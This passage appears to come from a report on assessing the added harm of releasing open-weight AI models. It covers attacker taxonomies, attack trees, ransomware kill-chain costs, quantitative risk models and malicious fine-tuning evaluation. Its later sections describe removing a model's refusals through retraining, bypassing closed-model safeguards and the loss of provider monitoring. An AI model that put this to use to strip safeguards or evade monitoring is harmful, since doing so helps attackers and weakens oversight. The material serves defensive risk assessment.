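Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved the right to relax protections that would otherwise apply. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison part of the test for whether a model is dangerous at all, so a model that adds little risk might never trigger the protections. Read literally, Meta's wording was the most permissive. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attack could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

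Developers revise these documents often, so a quotation from one needs a date. In its February 2025 policy, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to such policies, records that one developer replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model and listed the change in its changelog. A threshold for models that speed up AI research changed from "can or has been used" to "has been used", so it no longer covers a model that could be used this way but has not been.

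The case for these clauses is that safeguards take money and time, and may achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic argued that its contribution to risk would be small in that situation. Google DeepMind argued that some protections benefit society only if the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also fear losing business to less careful rivals, although none of the policies gives this as a reason.

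The argument is most convincing for security against theft. Spending heavily to stop criminals from stealing a model achieves little if they can download one that is just as capable. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this reasoning for security measures when the comparison is with open models, but it is less clear whether the code allows it for safety measures.

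For other safeguards, a company has to establish that the rival model is as capable as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that relaxing its own protections would not meaningfully raise total risk, all of which are hard to do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections while still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A company knows less about a rival's model, and the rival may exaggerate the model's abilities or keep some of its protections secret. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can download and test them, and their developers cannot monitor private copies. A clause that applied only to comparisons with open-weight models would therefore be easier to defend.

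The type of harm matters too. A hacker may need only one unprotected model, so a second might add little risk. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a popular service that relaxes its safeguards adds to the harm even if a rival relaxed its own first.

Williams and colleagues also worry that the least responsible developer would set the standard for everyone. They point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer partly addresses this worry by preventing OpenAI from matching the weakest safeguards, but the whole industry could still settle just above them.

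These clauses also affect the marginal risk of an open-weight release, because releasing a capable model with removable safeguards could trigger them. In the invented example, suppose closed developers respond to the new model by relaxing their own safeguards, which adds 5 units of harm a year. Annual harm after the release is then 155, and the release adds 25 units instead of 20. An assessor who assumes that other companies' safeguards will not change would miss the extra 5 units.

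## Describing attackers and the steps of an attack

Estimates of expected harm, with or without a release, depend on who the attackers are. A model that writes working attack code could give a beginner a new ability but save an intelligence service only a day's work. Before drawing conclusions about risk from a test result, an assessor therefore has to describe the attackers and the steps they must complete.

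### Five levels of attacker

The research organisation RAND (2024) sorts cyberattacks into five operational capacity (OC) levels by the resources behind them. It devised the levels to help AI companies protect secret model weights from theft. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
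|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Attack by a crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
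| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state group | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

The levels describe operations rather than people. An experienced hacker's untargeted attacks count as OC1, and the same state agency can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. Each level includes all the capacities of the levels below it, which makes the levels easy to rank but hides differences within each one. A disgruntled employee has much less money and skill than a ten-person gang, but both are classed as OC3 because a company has to invest about as much to stop either one.

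Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, so someone assessing a release uses the levels to describe people who download the model and use it to attack someone else. The figures for people, time and money still apply. Grouping insiders with gangs is less useful, because it reflects what an AI company would have to spend to defend itself.

### Six attributes in place of one scale

Zhang separates six attributes that the OC levels combine. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five.

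| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in running and modifying AI models | Writes prompts for an existing service | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knowledge of the harmful field, such as hacking, without AI | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | How people divide and coordinate work | One to four people who share every task | An institution of 100 or more |
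| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and access already available | Public resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to buy what is missing | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Duration, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Separating the first two attributes is particularly useful for open-weight models, because someone can be an expert at breaking into networks without knowing how to fine-tune a model, or the reverse.

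One of Zhang's example profiles is a criminal group of five with good AI skills, moderate funds, less than a week to work and little knowledge of its targets. A model would help this group most by researching targets and explaining unfamiliar attack methods, so Zhang suggests testing those abilities over several sessions. The other profile is a lone microbiology graduate who already knows the field and has months available, so Zhang would test how well the model helps with planning instead of testing its factual knowledge. Labeling both attackers "moderately capable" would hide the reason for testing the model differently in each case.

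Assigning attackers to tiers still takes judgement. Zhang describes the criminal group's infrastructure as rented, but places the group in the tier for attackers who own and control theirs.

Developers often describe attackers much more vaguely. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with no further explanation. The AI company Magic was more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, even though they cannot correct a mistaken assumption after release.

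### The same test result for different attackers

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 3% of independent attempts and each attempt costs $50. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. An evaluator who allows five attempts has a 14% chance of seeing the model succeed. An OC1 attacker who spends $1,000 can make 20 attempts and has a 46% chance of success. An OC2 attacker who spends $10,000 can make 200 attempts and is almost certain to succeed.

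This calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs only money. That is reasonable if the attacker practises on a private copy of the victim's software, but dozens of failures on a live network would probably alert someone.

Uplift is the improvement that comes from using the model, so an attack can have a high chance of success even when the uplift is small. Ten experienced professionals could perhaps break into the same network without AI, so the model would mostly save them time. For an amateur, it could make the attack possible. If the evaluators fine-tuned the model and built special software around it, their result applies to attackers who can do the same or can get the finished version from someone else.

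### Attack trees

After describing the attacker, the assessor has to work out how the attacker could reach the goal. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the goal at the top of a diagram and the ways to reach it on branches below. To open a safe, for example, a thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Opening the safe is an OR node because any one of these is enough, and its cost is that of the cheapest option. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud, so its cost is the sum of the costs of those two steps.

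We can apply this to a ransomware attack on the retailer from the earlier example. Suppose a gang can get into the retailer's network either by tricking an employee, which costs $2,000, or by exploiting a software flaw, which costs $20,000. It then spends $10,000 to spread through the network and $3,000 to encrypt the customer database and demand a ransom. The cheapest attack, which starts by tricking an employee, costs $15,000.

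Suppose a new model cuts the cost of one step, exploiting the flaw, by 85% to $3,000. Tricking an employee would still be the cheapest attack, at $15,000 in total. But if the retailer's login checks had already raised the cost of trickery to $50,000, the model would cut the total cost of the cheapest attack by more than half, from $33,000 to $16,000.

The tree also depends on the attacker. Schneier notes that bored graduate students probing a system are unlikely to resort to bribery or blackmail, whereas organised criminals may be willing to risk prison.

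### A ransomware attack in seven stages

A kill chain lists the steps of one attack route in order, whereas an attack tree is used to compare routes. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, which security teams call the Cyber Kill Chain. MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour in real incidents, lists tactics, which are goals such as gaining entry or copying data out, and techniques for achieving them, such as sending a malicious email attachment.

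The ransomware attack on the retailer could proceed as follows:

| Stage | What the gang does | What a model could make cheaper | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses the retailer and studies its staff and systems | Searching and summarising public information | Facts that the retailer keeps private |
| Weaponisation | Prepares malicious software | Writing, adapting and disguising code | The need to work on the retailer's actual systems |
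| Delivery | Sends the software, perhaps by email | Writing a convincing message | The employee's decision to open it |
| Exploitation | Gets the software to run | Finding a flaw and a way to use it | Whether the retailer has a usable flaw |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Solving technical problems and avoiding detection | The retailer's power to disconnect machines |
| Command and control | Directs the infected machines from outside | Writing commands and disguising traffic | The need for servers that stay online |
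| Actions on objectives | Encrypts records and demands payment | Sorting stolen files and drafting demands | The retailer's backups and its decision to pay |

A saving at one stage doesn't necessarily lead to more successful attacks, because the gang has to complete all seven. Hutchins and colleagues note that even an attacker with a previously unknown exploit can fail if defenders recognise tools or servers from an earlier attack.

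### Where AI would change the cost of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to identify the stages of an attack at which AI would reduce attackers' costs the most. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of work that used to require rare skill or a lot of time. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

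Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's incident data and a public database of major attacks. People had tried to use AI throughout the kill chain (the steps of an attack), from researching known flaws to finding sensitive documents in large collections of files. Using this evidence, the researchers selected seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, because they were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

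The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the cost of repeating thirteen high-impact attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and other expenses for every stage, assuming an attacker with the median skill of a Google security expert and no AI tools. The researchers converted labour into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

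| Stage | Average share of the attack's cost | Cases in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

Weaponisation and reconnaissance together make up about 55% of the average cost of an attack. If a model made both 90% cheaper, the whole attack would cost about half as much, whereas making installation free would save only 3%.

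These shares come from few estimates, and one case can change them a lot. Without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average cost of the final stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The cases were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so ordinary ransomware may have a different cost structure.

The assumed attacker matters here as well, because a stage that takes a Google expert two days may be impossible for a novice. The survey is therefore better evidence of where AI would save a professional money than of where it would let a novice succeed.

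The last steps of the method are to test a model on the bottlenecks and score the change in attack costs. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 11 of 50 challenges, though that result is now mainly of historical interest. They published success rates and a heat map of potential savings but no dollar estimates, so an assessor still has to work out how much a given test score would reduce the cost of an attack. Their more lasting finding is that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a compromised system.

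### Industry guidance on threat modelling

The search for bottlenecks also appears in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper advises developers to start with the worst plausible outcomes, using precedents such as the 2017 NotPetya attack, and to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaw, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage. It also advises them to state their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, identify where AI would help most, consider linking each scenario to particular capability tests, and update the threat model as attackers change their methods.

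The policies of Frontier Model Forum members mostly focus on two dangers: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out entire attacks without human help. The Forum acknowledges that these policies generally neglect skilled, well-funded groups, which may gain less from a model but could do the most damage. It also does not settle how to weigh a modest gain for many beginners against a large gain for one group.

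Some of the forum's advice, such as responding to worrying scenarios with refusals or closer monitoring of a model's outputs, works only for closed models.

### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights extends the possible attackers to people whom a closed service would refuse or ban, provided they have the skill to use the model. In Zhang's taxonomy, running a model independently requires the second tier of technical sophistication, and modifying its weights requires the fourth. But only one person needs the higher skill, because once someone has removed a model's refusals and shared the result, less skilled attackers can download it. A profile based only on a gang's own abilities may therefore underestimate what the gang can do.

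Attackers can also train the model for a particular kind of attack. Zhang places the purchase of a computing cluster for fine-tuning in the $50,000 to $1 million tier, and large-scale malicious fine-tuning in the $1 million to $10 million tier. Most amateurs can't afford to do this themselves, but they could still use a copy of a model that someone else has fine-tuned.

Attacks also become harder to detect, especially early in the kill chain, because nobody monitors private copies of an open-weight model. A gang can do much of its reconnaissance and weaponisation without touching the victim's network, so if it uses a closed model, the provider may be the only outsider able to notice. These two stages are also the most expensive in the Google survey, and the ones where AI could save attackers the most.

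The loss of monitoring also limits later research. One of Rodriguez and colleagues' main sources was a record of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini. Google could compile it because Gemini runs on Google's systems. Nobody can compile an equivalent record for private copies of an open-weight model, so if attackers switch to them, researchers could have less evidence of misuse even as it increases.

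### How well catalogues of past attacks fit AI

The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK are based on what human attackers have already done. Zhang argues that this makes them less suitable for decisions made before a model is released, when the attackers of interest may not have acted yet. The record of human attacks is also incomplete. RAND warns that the public learns of only some attacks, and that advanced groups often go undetected for years.

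AI could also undermine some assumptions behind the kill chain. Hutchins and colleagues describe intruders with "hands on the keyboard" who must reuse tools and servers to keep their attacks affordable, which helps defenders recognise them. A model that cheaply writes new code for each victim would weaken that defence. An autonomous agent, an AI system that plans and acts by itself, might not need anyone at the keyboard, and might try attack routes that people have found too tedious.

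A kill chain also shows one attack at a time, which hides changes in scale. Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies a year and breaks into two of them, a 2% success rate. If AI agents let it attack 5,000 companies at the same success rate, it will break into 100. The stages and the chance of success are the same, but the harm is 50 times as large. The Frontier Model Forum warns that autonomous systems could attack many targets at once, without the limits of a human operator's time and expertise.

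The OC levels describe operations "comparable to" those of a given number of people, so an assessor can place one person with many capable agents at OC3 if the results match those of a ten-person team.

Users can extend the other tools too. MITRE has a companion catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems, and Rodriguez and colleagues intend to keep updating their basket. An attack tree starts from a goal instead of past incidents, so it can include routes that nobody has tried. Schneier recommends asking someone else to look for missing branches. The broad stages of an attack will probably remain useful even if techniques change, since an AI agent still has to get into a network before it can encrypt the records there.

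Extending a catalogue of attacks takes time because someone has to observe or imagine a new attack route before adding it. A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, so it cannot wait for the first incident to reveal a new route. Before release, an assessor can look for new routes by giving AI agents a goal in a test network and letting them choose how to reach it. To account for scale, the assessor should also estimate how many targets an attacker could pursue at once and how much human work each would take.

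## Estimating added harm in numbers

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing security risk in money. The Open Group's standard *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst estimates how often losses will happen and how large they will be, then multiplies the two. Analysts can use the same calculation to estimate how much harm a model adds in an attack scenario.

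### Loss frequency times loss size

FAIR splits the frequency of losses into the number of attacks and the chance that each one succeeds:

expected annual loss = attacks per year × chance of success × average loss

The retailer's expected loss of $60,000 in the earlier example comes from this kind of calculation (0.3 × 0.1 × $2 million). In FAIR, the chance that an attack succeeds is called "vulnerability", a word that NIST uses for the weakness itself.

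An analyst who can't estimate one of these quantities directly can break it down further. The number of attacks depends on how often attackers come across a target and how likely they are to act when they do. According to The Open Group, that likelihood depends on how much attackers expect to gain, how much effort they expect to need and how much they fear being caught. An open-weight model could reduce the effort and also the fear, since no company watches what people do with a private copy.

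An attack's chance of success depends on how the attacker's capability compares with the strength of the target's controls. FAIR rates a control by the percentage of attackers it can resist. If a model makes every attacker more capable, the same password rule that used to stop 80% of them may stop only 60%.

Most of these inputs are uncertain, so The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* tells analysts to estimate ranges that will contain the true value 90% of the time. It includes a test for whether a range is wide enough. The analyst imagines choosing between two bets with a $1,000 prize. The first wins if the true value falls within the range, and the second is a spin of a wheel that wins 90% of the time. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% confident in the range and should widen it.

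Like the ISO standards, FAIR is written from the point of view of one organisation, in this case the asset's owner. Customers' losses count only when they lead to a loss for the owner, for example through a lawsuit, so someone assessing a model release also has to estimate the harm to everyone else.

### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated harm across all the victims of a given type of attack. The project, led by the organisation SaferAI, used four factors:

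annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

An actor can be one person or a gang. Counting actors separately from attempts shows whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to attempt more attacks.

The method has six stages. In the first, the researchers chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack: amateur phishing, data theft using purchased passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood websites with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by a leading state. In the second, they broke each scenario into the four factors, using steps from the ATT&CK catalogue to work out the probability of success.

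The third stage was to estimate the harm without AI, or with AI too weak to matter. Murray and colleagues published their full reasoning for ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, in which a gang of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in a public-facing system.

| Factor | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Reports on ransomware groups, narrowed by size, target and method |
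| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Staff time and the number of known successes |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | Estimated separately for each step | Product of nine steps |
| Ransom per success, allowing for victims who refuse to pay | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Industry surveys and payment data |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | An industry survey |

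Multiplying the most likely values, with damage rounded to $0.8 million, gives about $102 million a year.

Each number comes from a series of smaller guesses. The researchers reached the figure of ten gangs by first assuming that there were 700 ransomware affiliates, who rent tools from larger criminal groups. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people and that 80 of those gangs attacked companies of the right size. They then assumed that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that about 10 of the 32 broke in through software flaws.

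The estimate of 200 attempts depends partly on a guess about another factor, the success rate. One of the figures behind it, 350 attempts, came from dividing the number of known successes by an assumed success rate of 10%. Dividing by the study's own estimate of 6.4% would have given nearly 550. The researchers gave more weight to an estimate of 150 based on staff time, which doesn't depend on the success rate.

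### From test scores to estimates

In the fourth stage, the researchers looked for tests they could use to estimate how much a given AI system would help. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had linked one test to one risk factor. For the larger study, Murray and colleagues examined more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has about 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies paid rewards for, and the researchers used the version in which a model has to find the flaw itself.

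The researchers assigned one benchmark to each factor, using BountyBench to help estimate the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the chance of breaking in, and Cybench to help estimate movement through the network and the damage done. Some of these links are weak. For example, they used Cybench for ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography puzzles and stronger encryption might help a gang demand payment, but they acknowledged that ransom size might have little to do with either benchmark.

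Converting a score into a level of ability also involved rough approximations. The best BountyBench result available at the time came from OpenAI's o3, which had found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, which is close to 105, the sum of ranks 1 to 14, so the model was treated as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. It had found only two of those 14, along with three that were much harder.

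The fifth stage was expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements when there are no direct measurements. The researchers used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine considered only ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers asked each expert how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. For each of 50 combinations of factor and task, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them.

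For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. They also simulated estimates for the ransomware scenario to compare with the human experts' estimates. One human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

The last stage combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picked a value for each factor from the same expert's ranges, choosing likely values more often, and multiplied them to get one possible annual total. Using one expert per run preserved any tendency of that expert to be pessimistic about several factors at once. Repeating this many times (100,000 in the published ransomware results) showed how widely the totals varied.

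### Results and errors

In the models, expected harm was higher in seven of the nine scenarios at the level of AI available in late 2025. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. Expected harm was even higher for a hypothetical AI system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks.

No factor was consistently responsible for the increases. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor at the late-2025 level. The increases also showed no clear pattern by type of attacker, so the results don't support a general claim that AI helps amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

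The seven-out-of-nine result is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two exceptions, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, are also doubtful. Estimated harm fell in both, partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues calculated the mean of quantities such as the number of gangs as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. Narrowing the limits to 8 and 12 reduces it to 10, without any new reason to think that there are fewer gangs.

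The simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against small companies ranged widely, from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, about 200 times as much. Human experts expected much larger increases from AI than simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

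The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value only a third as large as the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Some experts gave narrow ranges even when their best guess was far from everyone else's. This suggests that they didn't treat disagreement as a reason for doubt, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since the whole group could be mistaken. The experts who reviewed the baseline figures also risked anchoring on them, because they saw a finished estimate before forming their own.

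Some of the disagreement was about how crime works, which a better hacking benchmark wouldn't settle. One argument against a large rise in the number of gangs was that technical skill isn't the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation. The LockBit group, for example, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old published ransomware and work alone, especially in countries with weak law enforcement.

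An assessor could skip the four factors and ask experts to estimate the total harm directly. Their estimate might be more accurate if they have used the model and know things that its benchmark scores don't measure. Multiplying separate estimates can also magnify errors. If all four factors are 50% too high, the product is about five times the true value. But the breakdown lets critics see which assumption they disagree with and replace it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and suggest using the results to compare risks and track whether they are rising or falling.

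### What a weight release changes

The study compares attackers who have AI with attackers who don't. It assumes attackers with AI can use all of a system's dangerous abilities, either by getting past a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Its results therefore can't show how much harm comes from publishing weights.

An assessor needs two estimates of each factor, one for the chosen baseline and one for after the release.

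| Factor | Why publishing weights might raise it | Why it might hardly change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | People whom closed services have banned can use the model | They may already have an adequate open-weight model, or lack criminal contacts |
| Attempts per group | No provider can limit use or close accounts | Staff time, hardware and fear of the police still limit attacks |
| Probability of success | Attackers can fine-tune the model for a particular kind of attack | The victim may have good network controls |
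| Damage per success | Attackers may reach more systems or find more valuable data | Ransoms depend heavily on what the victim can afford |

Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a model. They left it out themselves because safeguards were still easy enough to bypass that determined attackers could use most capabilities. The factor is worth including for an open-weight release because access is one of the main things the release changes.

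The access factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since criminals without access will still attack. In an invented example, a type of attack causes $60 million of harm a year without AI and would cause $110 million if every group had unrestricted access to a certain model, so AI could add up to $50 million. If 70% of groups already have that access through a closed service, annual harm is $60 million + 0.7 × $50 million, or $95 million. If publishing the weights raises access to 95%, annual harm rises to $107.5 million, so the release adds $12.5 million. This calculation assumes that all groups cause similar amounts of harm and gain equally from the model.

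### A worked example

Suppose an assessor compares a new release with the models that attackers can already use. Again with invented figures, 120 groups each make 12 serious attempts a year, 6% succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage:

120 × 12 × 0.06 × $1 million = $86.4 million a year

The assessor expects the release to raise the number of groups to 130, the attempts per group to 13 and the success rate to 6.5%, with no change in damage:

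130 × 13 × 0.065 × $1 million ≈ $109.9 million a year

The release adds about $23.5 million a year in expected harm. Each of the three factors rises by about 8%, but together they raise expected harm by 27%, because 1.083 × 1.083 × 1.083 is about 1.27. An assessor who looked at each factor separately might call every change minor and miss the size of the combined increase.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs:

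| Change to the example | Harm before release | Harm after release | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $86.4 million | $109.9 million | $23.5 million |
| Success rate stays at 6% after release | $86.4 million | $101.4 million | $15.0 million |
| Success rate rises to 7% after release | $86.4 million | $118.3 million | $31.9 million |
| Damage is $2 million in both cases | $172.8 million | $219.7 million | $46.9 million |

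If the success rate after release is 7% rather than 6%, the added harm more than doubles. A capability test would have to be very informative to distinguish those two rates, particularly since it measures performance on test tasks rather than success against real companies.

Doubling the damage in both cases doubles the added harm in dollars but leaves the increase at 27%. An error that multiplies both damage estimates by the same factor does not change the percentage, so an assessor who knows little about the typical loss may still be able to estimate the proportional change.

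Errors that affect only one of the two totals are more serious. If each total could be wrong by 10% in either direction, independently of the other, the added harm could be anywhere from about $4 million to $43 million. It is usually better to estimate how much the release would change each factor than to build two separate totals and subtract. In a Monte Carlo simulation, each run should use the same "before" and "after" value for anything the release doesn't affect, such as the cost of restoring a company's computers.

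The calculation also treats the factors as independent, though in practice they may not be. If attacks succeed more often, crime pays better and more groups may join, but a gang that reaches its income target sooner might make fewer attempts. The example also assumes that defenders do nothing new.

### Severity scores and coloured grids

Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The base score depends on features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet, whether they must log in first, and how badly an attack would affect the system.

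CVSS can't be used to estimate added harm because it leaves out most of the relevant factors, including the number of attackers, how often they try and what a successful attack costs. A flaw's base score is the same whether ten gangs or a thousand can exploit it. Teams can adjust the score according to whether working attack code exists, which a model might help write, but the adjusted score still omits those factors. The scores also aren't quantities of harm. A flaw rated 8 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one rated 4, and adding up the scores of all the flaws a model can find wouldn't give an expected loss.

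A risk matrix is a grid that rates risk by both likelihood and impact, usually with colours from green to red. Its categories are too coarse to measure a change in risk. In the worked example, if amber covers annual harm from $10 million to $500 million, the release doesn't change the colour, so the matrix doesn't show its effect. If red starts at $100 million, the same release moves the risk from amber to red. The colour depends on where the boundaries are set, and it doesn't show whether the release added $23 million or $230 million.

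Colours are also hard to combine. A release might add a little harm in each of ten scenarios, but ten amber ratings can't be added into a total. A matrix can help a team choose which scenarios to study in detail, but after that the assessor needs ranges in common units. The Open Group also warns against reporting results more precisely than the inputs support. The $109.9 million in the example would be better reported as "roughly $110 million", with a range.

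### When models outgrow the benchmarks

One of the study's requirements was that current models not be close to solving the whole benchmark. Cybench met this requirement in 2025, but scores were rising quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks Anthropic tested it on, including about 99% of the easy ones, half of the medium ones and 14% of the hard ones. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable, so Cybench very probably no longer distinguishes between them, though it may still distinguish between weaker models.

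BountyBench left more room for higher scores, since the best score in the study was 12.5%. But that score came from o3, and the public leaderboard had no results for newer models when Murray and colleagues did their work. They said this probably led them to underestimate what AI could already do. The o3 score doesn't show how well the benchmark distinguishes between models released a year later, so an assessor would have to run it on both the new model and its existing rivals.

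Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly all of its tasks, the mapping gives the same estimate of harm for every model that can solve the hardest task, however much more the model can do. If an existing open-weight model and a new release both reached that point, the mapping would assign them the same number of attackers, success rate and damage. The estimated marginal risk would then be zero, even if the new model were far better at breaking into real networks.

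The estimates for that top level were also forecasts, because the experts made them before any model could solve all the tasks. The human experts' estimates had the longest tails at that level. Now that models are approaching or passing it, researchers can compare the forecasts with actual ransomware losses, but they can't extend the forecasts to stronger models without new evidence.

Adding harder tasks would restore the differences between models, but experts would then have to estimate what each new task implies about real attacks. This elicitation takes weeks or months, and developers may release several new models in that time. A more direct approach is to test the new model and the existing ones on the same steps of a realistic attack, and use the difference in results to estimate how much each factor would change.

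## Testing what a model's weights add

An assessor comparing a new model with its rivals must first decide which version of each to test. Developers of open-weight models have often reported only the released model's refusal rate on unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests the model as released, but a determined attacker can retrain it.

Their own study of gpt-oss shows how much the choice matters. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what the model knew. After further training, it scored above the approximate level of human experts.

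### Testing the version an attacker could make

Wallace and colleagues call their method malicious fine-tuning. It covers two things an attacker might do. The first is to train the model to stop refusing, which is common, and people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models. The second is to train the model to be better at the dangerous task. That takes more skill and money, although it can also happen by accident when someone trains a model for legitimate security work or science.

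Retraining is only part of what an attacker can do, so a worst-case test also needs:

- the tools an attacker would use, such as a web browser and a command line
- software that helps the model plan and keep track of a long task, which researchers call a scaffold
- enough repeated attempts to match the attacker's patience and budget
- rival models, ideally prepared in the same way

The assessor has to specify the imagined attacker's skill and budget. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, the ability to collect specialist training data, and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This is a sensible worst case even though few criminals fit the description, because modified copies of a model spread.

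A developer that tests its own model also has a reason to stop testing early. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to review its method, including METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited it to suggestions relevant to catastrophic risk that staff could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR could improve the study through these recommendations, but it reviewed OpenAI's method and did not independently repeat the tests.

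### The gpt-oss study

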